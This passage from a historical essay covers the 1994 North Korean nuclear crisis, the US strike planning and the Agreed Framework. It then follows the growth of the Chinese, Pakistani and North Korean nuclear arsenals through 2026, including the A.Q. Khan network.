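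Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, called a nuclear-armed North Korea the most serious threat to peace in East Asia. But late in 1991 he told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to consider "military measures", because discussing them "could jeopardize our initial diplomatic strategy". *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler 2017) quotes this advice from a briefing book for a White House meeting that December. Cheney's objection was tactical and left force available if diplomacy failed. His colleagues suspected that North Korea was negotiating in bad faith, and they discussed economic "nooses" to tighten if it kept stalling.

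### What the inspectors measured

North Korea finally accepted inspections, and on 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said that its reprocessing plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990. According to the declaration, the plant had recovered about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods.

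The inspectors checked this claim with a method the agency had developed for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled fresh plutonium, and laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed the traces. The method can detect a few femtograms (quadrillionths of a gram) of plutonium, so cleaning up before an inspection is very hard.

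Analysts can use such traces to work out when a plant separated the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 13.2 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so any found in a later sample has formed since then. If a sample holds an amount x of americium-241 and y of plutonium-241, its age in years is ln((x + y)/y) divided by 0.053. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year, 10 percent in two years and 15 percent in three. The Yongbyon samples indicated campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than a single campaign in 1990.

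According to Albright, two other measurements did not match the declaration. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, the plutonium it recovers and the traces it loses to waste should contain the same mix of isotopes. At Yongbyon the share of plutonium-240 in the waste differed from the share in the product, so the operators had probably processed other fuel as well. The isotopes also showed that the fuel had spent more time in the reactor, or been irradiated at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

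North Korean officials answered that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might account for a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the traces in the glove boxes. The operators' cleaning solvents could in theory have distorted the dates, so inspectors also sampled nearby places where nobody had used them and found the same inconsistencies.

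The measurements proved that the declaration was false but not by how much. The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams if it came from fuel for a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. Testing the waste might show which, and in the fall of 1992 the IAEA received intelligence on two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden some. One was an outdoor waste site that workers had covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a two-story building near the reprocessing plant, which appeared to have only one story in later satellite photographs because workers had piled soil around the lower floor. Inspectors had visited that building in September, before they saw the photographs, and had noticed no basement.

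North Korea refused to let the inspectors return, saying both places were military sites. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded "special inspections" of the two sites and gave North Korea a month to agree. On 12 March North Korea became the first member to announce that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a member to leave on three months' notice if its supreme interests are in danger.

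Berry reports two explanations that specialists offered at the time. North Korean leaders may have been shocked at how much the inspectors could learn from a few wipes, and may have feared what the waste would reveal. Or Kim Jong Il, the son and heir of the country's ruler, Kim Il Sung, may have wanted to show his army that he was tough. The allies' resumption of Team Spirit that year may have been a third motive. The timing favors the first explanation, since the announcement came 13 days before the inspection deadline, but all three motives could have played a part. In June, after talks in New York with Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, North Korea suspended its withdrawal just before it was due to take effect.

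For the next year American officials tried to get the inspectors back to work. Pentagon officials argued that limiting future plutonium production mattered more than finding out about past production. President Bill Clinton's government overruled them and refused high-level talks unless North Korea preserved the evidence of what it had done in 1989.

### Unloading the reactor

That evidence was in the reactor's fuel rods. North Korea had shut the reactor down in 1989, for about 70 days according to one American official. North Korea said it had removed only damaged rods, and that the rest of the fuel dated from 1986. If the operators had replaced much of the core in 1989, the replacement rods would show five years of use instead of eight.

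In April 1994 North Korea shut the reactor down again to refuel it. The IAEA wanted to watch and to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions. It needed to know the positions because fuel at the center of a core gets several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod could be a new one from the center or an old one from the edge. North Korea offered to let inspectors take samples after the rods had gone into a storage pond. The inspectors refused because nobody could tell by then where in the core each rod had been.

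The operators began unloading the fuel around 10 May without waiting for an agreement. They had told the IAEA that the job would take two months, but they worked around the clock with a second unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. By 27 May they had removed almost half the fuel. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and by the middle of the month nearly all of the roughly 7,700 rods were in the pond.

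American officials had now lost the evidence whose preservation they had made a condition for talks, and North Korea had a large new supply of plutonium that it could start separating within months. The pond and the reprocessing plant stood on a known site, and inspectors were still watching the fuel, but once the plant had separated the plutonium, North Korea could move it elsewhere by truck.

A reactor of the Yongbyon type makes about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running at 25 megawatts for 80 percent of the time, the reactor would make about 6.6 kilograms a year (25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.9 grams). Its operators probably never ran it that well, so Albright based his plutonium estimates on the fuel instead.

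He compared the reactor with similar British ones and concluded that the 1989 shutdown would have given the operators time to remove at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the inspectors' samples implied that each tonne held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The 25 to 50 tonnes removed would then have contained 7 to 14 kilograms, of which a plant that lost a tenth in processing would have recovered 6 to 13. The fuel unloaded in 1994 had produced more heat, probably 400 to 800 megawatt-days per tonne. At the middle value of 600, and with 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, 48 tonnes of fuel would have held about 26 kilograms. Albright's estimate was 25, give or take 8.

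| Source of the plutonium | Uranium fuel | Plutonium | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged rods that North Korea declared | About 0.45 tonnes | 0.09 kg separated | None |
| Fuel possibly removed in 1989 | 25 to 50 tonnes | 6 to 13 kg separated | One, perhaps two |
| Fuel removed in spring 1994 | 48 tonnes | About 25 kg, still in the fuel | Four or five |
| Larger Yongbyon reactor, once finished | | 40 to 53 kg a year | Eight to ten a year |

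The 1989 range is an upper bound, and Albright warned that official estimates might be too high because nobody wanted to be the one who underestimated. American officials also disagreed about whether North Korea had built a bomb with this plutonium. CIA director James Woolsey thought it had enough for a bomb but had not built one, while Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, believed it already had at least one.

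The time left to act depended on how soon North Korea could extract plutonium from the fuel it unloaded in 1994. Operators would normally let the fuel cool for two or three months, and Albright calculated that the plant could then process all of it in three and a half to five months. At that rate, it would produce the first bomb's worth of plutonium within about a month of starting. In March, inspectors had also found a nearly complete second processing line, which would double the plant's capacity.

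### The strike plan

William Perry, who became secretary of defense in February 1994, ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense and no relation to Jimmy Carter, gave the fullest public account of the plan in an interview for Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003) and in the Harvard Magazine article *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003).

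The plan used conventional precision weapons, which fighters, long-range bombers or cruise missiles could deliver, alone or in combination. The targets were the reactor, the fuel factory, the reprocessing plant and the unfinished reactors. Planners studied each building to find where a hit would destroy it, and they expected the strike to set the program back by many years.

Better weapons had removed the difficulty that troubled the Joint Chiefs in 1963, when wrecking a few Chinese plants would have taken a great many sorties. If a guided bomb has, say, an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, two bombs raise the chance to 96 percent. Cruise missiles would also have spared American pilots the risk of flying over North Korea.

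The planners' main technical worry was that the reactor's graphite could catch fire, as Chernobyl's did in 1986, and that the fire could carry fission products downwind. Ashton Carter said the planners were "very confident" of avoiding this. They expected the bombs to bring the building down on top of the reactor and bury the plutonium. He and Perry made the same claim in a 2002 newspaper article, which Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002) summarizes.

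Nobody has ever tested such a method on a working reactor, so this confidence came from engineering analysis. The accounts also do not quite fit the dates. Ashton Carter recalled that North Korea was still preparing to remove the fuel in June 1994, but by the middle of that month nearly all of it was in the pond. With the reactor almost empty, a strike would have carried less danger of a radioactive cloud from it, but collapsing the building would no longer have buried the plutonium. The bombs would have had to bury the pond instead, and Carter's list of targets does not mention the pond. Destroying the reprocessing plant would still have delayed North Korea's use of the fuel by some years.

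No version of the plan could reach the plutonium that North Korea might have separated before 1992. Ashton Carter wrote that nobody outside the country knew where it was.

### The war that might follow

Ashton Carter called the strike itself "surgical" but thought its consequences would be "far from surgical". North Korea had about a million soldiers, many of them near the border, and thousands of artillery pieces within reach of greater Seoul, whose center is about 50 kilometers from the border. In March 1994 a North Korean delegate told South Korean negotiators that if war broke out, Seoul would become "a sea of fire" (Financial News, 2026).

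The Americans had no doubt they would win. In 1998 Perry told the South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, that American and South Korean forces would "undoubtedly win the war" but that it would involve "many casualties".

The usual figure for those casualties is 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel in the first 90 days. An Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews (2017) credits it to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the Washington Post reporter Don Oberdorfer. He wrote that military leaders gave Clinton the estimate at a secret briefing in May 1994. The figure is plausible, but it rests on a journalist's account, and how the Pentagon calculated it is unclear.

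The estimate counts both killed and wounded. The United States kept about 37,000 troops in South Korea, so it could have suffered 52,000 casualties only after large reinforcements arrived. The South Korean figure equals roughly three-quarters of the country's active forces. Both figures exclude South Korean civilians, although much of the fighting would have taken place in and around a metropolitan area of nearly 20 million people. They also exclude North Koreans and any casualties after the first three months.

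General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, said in PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted* that he told Clinton to keep two numbers in mind, one million people killed and one trillion dollars spent. According to Luck, Clinton answered that nobody had told him that before. Ashton Carter gave lower figures. He told Frontline that the planners expected "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", and wrote in Harvard Magazine that there could be hundreds of thousands of casualties.

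All these estimates assume that North Korea would respond to a strike by invading or shelling the South. Ashton Carter thought it might not. Washington could warn Kim Il Sung beforehand that the United States would destroy his government if he attacked South Korea. Kim would then have to choose between accepting the loss of some buildings and losing power. But North Korean officials had said they would fight, and Ashton Carter admitted that nobody could assure the president that they were bluffing. If Oberdorfer's figures are right, even a one-in-ten chance of war would mean some 54,000 military casualties on average. Ashton Carter still thought the risk "worth running", because he considered a nuclear-armed North Korea more dangerous. He feared that it might sell plutonium to other states or to terrorists, and that its weapons could fall into the hands of warlords if the government collapsed.

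The warning he proposed would also have been hard to believe. A responsible government would not have bombed Yongbyon without first sending more troops and evacuating American civilians, in case Kim retaliated. To North Korean commanders, those preparations would have looked like the start of an invasion. Three years earlier, they had watched the United States spend months moving forces to Saudi Arabia before attacking Iraq. They might have struck before this new buildup was complete.

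South Korean officials were at least as worried as the Americans. In April 1994 Perry met the defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, in Seoul. The National Security Archive (2014) has published a summary of the American cable about the meeting. Perry said the allies would not start a war but should not invite one by being weak. Rhee agreed and said another war would be a hundred times worse than the last, in which he counted two million casualties. "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," he said. The summary does not mention a strike, but any strike that led to war would have exposed South Korea to the destruction he described.

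### Sanctions, reinforcements and Jimmy Carter

The Clinton administration tried sanctions first. On 3 June it broke off talks with North Korea and announced that it would go to the UN Security Council. China and Japan objected to sanctions, so American diplomats proposed phasing them in. On 10 June the IAEA suspended its technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea then left the agency but let the inspectors at the pond stay.

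North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so the Pentagon prepared for a North Korean attack. Its options ranged from sending support personnel to sending a second aircraft carrier and squadrons of fighters and bombers. The Washington Post reported that week that officials worried that reinforcements would provoke an invasion, but that too few would leave the American forces exposed. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, a Republican, had the article printed in the Congressional Record (D'Amato 1994, *President Clinton's Korea Policy*).

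On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were meeting at the White House to choose among the options, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He had gone there as a private citizen, with Clinton's approval, because he feared that the dispute was heading toward war. Carter reported that Kim Il Sung was willing to freeze the nuclear program and let the inspectors stay, and then announced this on CNN.

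Clinton's advisers were angry that Jimmy Carter had gone public, but they spent the rest of the day writing a reply. They set three conditions for talks: North Korea must not refuel the reactor, must not reprocess the fuel in the pond, and must let the inspectors stay. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, read the statement to Carter over the telephone and told him that the push for sanctions would continue. The next day Carter told Kim, in front of a television crew, that Washington had stopped pursuing sanctions. An American official complained to the Post that Carter was "creating his own reality."

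On 22 June Clinton announced that North Korea had agreed to the freeze, and he suspended the sanctions drive. He had dropped his demand that North Korea let the inspectors trace the plutonium from 1989 before any high-level talks. The Pentagon officials whom he had overruled earlier had wanted much the same policy. Zalmay Khalilzad, who had headed policy planning at the Pentagon under Bush, said that Washington was now doing "the very thing that we said was unacceptable". But Clinton had little choice about the demand, because the unloading had already destroyed the best evidence.

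### The Agreed Framework

Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, two weeks before he was due to meet the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam. Kim Jong Il's negotiators resumed talks with Gallucci in Geneva in August, and on 21 October the two sides signed the Agreed Framework.

In the main exchange, North Korea would give up its graphite reactors, and an international consortium would build it two light-water reactors, the type most nuclear power stations use. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but operators have to shut them down to remove the fuel, which makes diversion easier to notice. The plutonium they make in normal operation is less suited to weapons, and North Korea would have depended on foreign suppliers for the reactors' enriched uranium fuel. Until the first light-water reactor was running, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil to replace the energy that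 North Korea claimed to be giving up.

Neither side trusted the other, so the negotiators tied each step to one that the other side had to take:

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze the reactors and the reprocessing plant, with IAEA monitoring; store the 1994 fuel safely; stay in the treaty | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year; ease trade restrictions; work toward opening liaison offices |
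| When much of the first new reactor is built | Account fully for past plutonium, with any inspections the IAEA considers necessary | Deliver the reactor's key nuclear parts only after that |
| By completion of the project, with 2003 as the target | Let the 1994 fuel leave the country; dismantle the old reactors and the reprocessing plant | Finish both reactors, with a total output of about 2,000 megawatts |

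The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. South Korea was to pay the largest share of the cost. A State Department memo that November put the South Korean contribution at about $3 billion, and the public there was not enthusiastic about paying it. Kim Young-sam's government had worried all summer that Washington was moving too quickly and conceding too much.

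The freeze took effect at once, but North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium production until years later. It did not have to let inspectors see the suspected waste sites until it was about to receive the most valuable parts of the new reactors. Critics saw the deal as rewarding North Korea for obeying a treaty it had already signed. The negotiators argued that the fuel unloaded in 1994 and the unfinished reactors were a much greater danger than any plutonium produced earlier.

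Albright's estimates support the negotiators' case. He projected that, without a freeze, the small reactor and the larger one at Yongbyon would together have produced about 265 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2002, enough for some 50 weapons at about 5 kilograms each. In 2003 Ashton Carter also put the number at 50. Both estimates assume that North Korea would have finished the larger reactor and run it well, which was far from certain for so poor a country. But even the 25 kilograms of plutonium in the pond was two to four times as much as North Korea could have separated before, and that fuel stayed under inspection until the deal collapsed in late 2002.

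The agreement also set no limits on missiles. Inspectors could confirm that the plants at Yongbyon were idle, but they had no regular way to look for a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant elsewhere, and North Korea did start a uranium program.

### Who stopped the strike

In an interview summarized in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000), Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president during the crisis, claimed that his last-minute telephone call to Clinton had stopped an air strike in June 1994. He wrote in his memoirs, as The Japan Times' *Thank Kim Young-sam for preserving the peace* (2015) recounts, that he had warned Clinton that a strike would immediately lead North Korea to fire on South Korean cities. In Fox News' *Clinton and former South Korean president argued over attacking North*, he described Clinton as "very determined" to bomb and said he had refused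 to send South Korean troops in support.

The details of Kim's story changed. In the Fox News version, the American fleet off the coast consisted of one aircraft carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers. In the 2009 version, reported in Na's *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (2009), it had two carriers and 33 destroyers, which would have been most of the destroyers in the US Navy. A fact-check in Daum's *S. Korean presidential contender claims N. Korea wouldn't have nukes* found it unclear whether Kim had prevented the bombing.

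Clinton does not seem to have been about to order a strike. The Security Council would have needed weeks to pass a sanctions resolution, and the first mild measures would have taken effect 30 days after that. The fuel in the pond would be too radioactive to handle for another month or two, so Clinton had time to wait. On 16 June his advisers were asking him to choose reinforcements, and Perry had told Rhee in April that the allies would not start a war. The crisis had eased by the time Clinton and Kim Young-sam spoke by telephone on 22 June. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1994), Clinton welcomed the plan for a Korean summit.

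Kim may well have objected strongly to an American attack, in a call or through diplomats, and later remembered a plan to strike as a decision to strike. His objection would have mattered, because the United States could not fight a war in Korea without South Korean troops and bases. Perry and Ashton Carter wrote in "The Crisis Last Time," in The New York Times, that an American strategy toward North Korea needed the support of South Korea and Japan to succeed. Kim's opposition probably helped keep the strike plan in reserve, whether or not he ever stopped an order.

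Jimmy Carter has a better claim to have ended the crisis, since the sanctions drive and the reinforcements, either of which could have started a war without any American strike, stopped within days of his visit. But he brought back little new. Gary Ackerman, a Democratic congressman who had been to Pyongyang the previous October, said that North Korea had floated "almost everything" in the offer before. Carter's main contribution may have been to give both governments a way to retreat in public. Kim Il Sung could make his concession to a former president who had come to see him, and Clinton could accept an offer he would have found hard to accept from a North Korean diplomat.

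Perry and other officials give more credit to their own firmness. In 2017 Perry recalled that Washington had said it would not permit a North Korean bomb, and "then we really meant it". The timing fits this, because Kim made his offer the week American diplomats circulated their sanctions resolution. It also fits the opposite reading. Michael Gordon wrote in the New York Times that week that the White House had come close to imposing sanctions and sending reinforcements, "was nervous about what it saw" and tried diplomacy again. Both may be true, since each government had good reason to fear the other. Clinton's advisers also deserve credit for the terms. Jimmy Carter had reported only a general freeze, and they added the explicit bans on refueling and reprocessing, which kept the 25 kilograms out of North Korean bombs for eight years.

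By 2008, when North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon, Kim Young-sam reportedly regretted having opposed the strike. An American diplomatic cable from that year is said to record his regret. The report is secondhand, and it can show only that he believed his opposition was decisive.

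## What the three programs became, 1964–2026

In January 2026, China, Pakistan and North Korea together had about 850 nuclear warheads, about 7 percent of the world's total. The estimates in the table come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Country | First test | Warheads, January 2026 | Main uncertainty |
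|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16 October 1964 | About 620 | How many warheads it has made for its new missile silos |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | About 170 | How much fissile material it has made |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | About 60 assembled, with fissile material for at least 90 | How much uranium its uninspected plants enrich |

None of the three governments publishes how many warheads it has. Analysts estimate the number from satellite photographs, military parades, other governments' statements and the likely output of each country's plants. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on the SIPRI estimates and also lead the team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that produces the other widely quoted ones, so agreement between the two sets of figures is not independent confirmation.

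### China's small arsenal and its recent growth

China went from its first bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a second stage that contains fusion fuel and can release hundreds of times as much energy. In October 1966 a Chinese missile carried a live nuclear warhead across the desert to Lop Nur. On 17 June 1967, 32 months after China's first nuclear test, a bomber dropped a hydrogen bomb there with a yield of about 3.3 megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had needed more than seven years to get from its first test to a hydrogen bomb, and France, which first tested in 1960, did not test one until 1968.

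China then built surprisingly few weapons. It deployed its first missile that could reach the continental United States, the DF-5, in 1981, and still had only about 20 two decades later. It stored the warheads separately from the missiles, and it stopped making weapons-grade plutonium in the 1980s. Mao had wanted the bomb so that other countries could not bully China, and he and his successors seem to have thought that a few weapons likely to survive an attack were enough for that.

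American intelligence agencies repeatedly expected China to build a larger arsenal than it did. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, predicted in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

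The large expansion that American analysts had wrongly predicted for decades began around then. In 2021 independent researchers found three new fields with more than 300 missile silos in satellite images of China's northern deserts. By the Pentagon's count, China's stockpile reached the low 600s of warheads in 2024, about three times its size in 2020. According to SIPRI, China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but far fewer warheads.

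The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by then would now require China to add 75 to 95 a year. SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025, and according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026), the Pentagon itself reported slower production in 2024. The present total is also uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's count only by assuming that China had made up to 160 warheads for the new silos.

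Fissile material may come to limit the size of China's arsenal. An independent panel estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues think could support about 1,000 warheads. To go far beyond that, China would have to produce more. It reportedly started two large centrifuge plants in 2023, one of them at Lanzhou, where American planners in 1963 had considered bombing the old diffusion plant. It is also building two fast-breeder reactors on the coast. By some estimates they could make 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 65 to 80 warheads at 4 or 5 kilograms each. The Chinese government says the reactors are for civilian use only.

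### The Soviet question of August 1969

In July 1963 Harriman told Khrushchev in Moscow that Chinese rockets might one day be aimed at the city. Khrushchev made light of the idea and asked whether Kennedy trembled at the thought of British and French missiles hitting Washington, according to the historian Jonathan Hunt. His successors were more worried. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. Soviet forces struck back there two weeks later and again on the border of Xinjiang in August.

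Over lunch on 18 August, Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov argued that such an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao so badly that his rivals could replace him. Six years earlier, Kennedy had instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would accept American action against China's program.

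Richard Nixon's government did not want this attack. By Henry Kissinger's account, Nixon had told his National Security Council a few days before the lunch that it was against American interests to let China be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the border conflict turned into a wider war. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at the Beijing airport, and border talks began the following month. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack, so most of them left Beijing in October.

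When Davydov asked his question, China had tested eight nuclear devices. It had some bombers and a missile with a range of about 1,200 kilometers, enough to reach cities in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet air force might have destroyed all these weapons on the ground, but its commanders could not have been sure of doing so. Robert Johnson had given this uncertainty as a reason why striking China would become much harder once it had a stockpile.

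Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously intended to attack. Soviet leaders had reason to fear a long land war with a country of 800 million people, and they knew by September that Washington disapproved. China's few bombs probably added to their caution, but nobody can say how much. The bombs had also given Soviet officials a reason to consider attacking.

### Pakistan's bomb and its salesman

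Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, built the centrifuge plant at Kahuta. (He was not related to Munir Ahmad Khan, his rival at the Atomic Energy Commission.) In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for a European consortium, and he took the consortium's designs and a list of its suppliers back to Pakistan. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982. Kenneth Adelman's warning to Reagan in 1986 suggests that Pakistan could build a bomb by then at the latest, and in early 1987 Khan told an Indian journalist that it had one.

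American law by then required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificate as long as Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and once more after they left in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush refused to sign, and the United States cut off most of its aid and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had begun to pay for. Pakistan had received American aid for eight years while it built the bomb.

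India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May and claimed six explosions. Its scientists put the largest yield at about 40 kilotons, but foreign seismologists estimated a much smaller yield from the size of the tremors.

In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020, according to Eastern Eye's *Pakistan holds 170 nuclear warheads, potential for 200 by 2025*. Pakistan passed that range long before 2020. Kristensen, Norris and Diamond (2018), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that it had 140 to 150 warheads by 2018. The agency erred in the other direction on China, also in 1999, when it predicted about twice as many warheads as China turned out to have. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, think Pakistan's arsenal could reach about 200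 by the late 2020s, though their estimate of 170 has not risen for several years.

Khan had bought parts for Kahuta from firms in Europe through a web of middlemen. From the late 1980s he and many of the same people sold the technology on:

| Buyer | What the network supplied | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Centrifuge drawings, sample machines and later parts for some 500 centrifuges | Iran's first working centrifuge, the IR-1, which follows the Pakistani design |
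| North Korea, in the 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges, by the later account of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf | Help toward a uranium program, which the 1994 freeze did not cover |
| Libya, from 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more and drawings of a bomb | Libya gave everything up in December 2003 |

These are only the sales that investigators could trace, and Laufer (2005) warned in his chronology of the network that the full extent of Khan's dealings is unknown. Robert Nelson, a science fellow quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, said that Pakistan gave North Korea nuclear technology in exchange for ballistic missile technology. A trade between two governments would have needed the help of Pakistan's army, whose leaders have always said that Khan acted alone. Khan retracted his confession years later, and it is still unclear how much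 his superiors knew.

Libya placed the most ambitious order, for 10,000 centrifuges of Khan's second model, which together could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Most of them never arrived. In October 2003 American and British agents had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, and two months later Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his program. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* recounts that inspectors then went to Libya and learned how the network worked. The papers Libya handed over included drawings for a bomb that China had tested in the 1960s. China is widely believed to have given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s.

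Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest for five years. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of Khan's network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, has objected to the popular label "nuclear Wal-Mart" because the network sold centrifuges and, in at least one case, a bomb design, but no finished weapons. He still concluded that Libya could have had a bomb within a few years if the network had not been exposed. He also blamed the network for the breakdown of the Agreed Framework with North Korea.

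### How the Korean freeze ended

The freeze lasted eight years. Technicians sealed the 1994 fuel in cans while inspectors watched. The small reactor at Yongbyon stood idle during years when it could have produced enough plutonium for about eight more weapons. Stopping construction of the two bigger reactors in 1994 had the largest effect. Their metal and concrete decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them, which prevented many more bombs than freezing the fuel did, even if the reactors would have run far below Albright's projection.

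In the summer of 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that North Korea was buying equipment for a large centrifuge plant. That October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said afterward that the officials had admitted to a uranium program, which North Korea then denied. In November the consortium that supplied fuel oil under the 1994 agreement voted to stop the deliveries. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it owed no further notice because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal with one day left in the notice period.

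Fitzpatrick is right that Khan's sales triggered the agreement's collapse, but several senior officials in George W. Bush's government had wanted to end the deal before they saw the intelligence. One of them, John Bolton, later wrote that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. The consortium building the promised reactors was also years late and poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Bush's officials could fairly reply that North Korea had cheated, and that no president could easily keep shipping oil to a government that was secretly working on another route to the bomb.

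American officials gave up the controls on plutonium that North Korea could use within months to punish it for a uranium program that was still years from producing much. By 2007 they admitted having only moderate confidence that North Korea had been building a production-scale plant.

North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that they had reprocessed all the fuel between mid-January and the end of June 2003. That is slightly longer than the three and a half to five months Albright had calculated in 1994. When Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, the cooling pond was empty. His hosts handed him a glass jar containing a piece of metal that was warm and heavy enough to be plutonium. If the plant had lost a tenth of the roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium in the fuel, it would have recovered about 22, enough for about four bombs.

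### Six tests and the uranium plants

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The explosion was much smaller than the yield of about 4 kilotons it had told China to expect. Five more tests followed, all underground at Punggye-ri in the northeast.

Seismologists can estimate the yield of such a test from the strength of its tremor. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The last column of the table gives the yields calculated with this formula from the US Geological Survey's published magnitudes.

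| Date | Magnitude | Yield from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 kilotons |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 kilotons |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 kilotons |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 kilotons |

These figures are rough, because the same explosion produces a weaker tremor when buried deeper. Most published estimates for the last test lie between 100 and 250 kilotons. North Korea said the device was a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. The yield makes that claim plausible but does not prove it, since a big fission bomb with some fusion fuel added could reach the lower end of the range.

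North Korea had also turned to enriched uranium. In November 2010 its officials showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was inside a former fuel factory that inspectors had known well until North Korea expelled them for good in April 2009. No country new to centrifuges could have set up so many in 19 months, so North Korea must have run an earlier plant somewhere else. Analysts later identified a likely site at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

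North Korea is still expanding its enrichment facilities. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists suspected enrichment plants at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that there were four plants and that they ran every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In November 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, reported another extension to the original Yongbyon plant, the exterior of which North Korea had built in about six weeks. Satellite photographs can't show how many centrifuges the building holds. Grossi also reported that the small reactor at the center of the 1994 crisis was probably still running.

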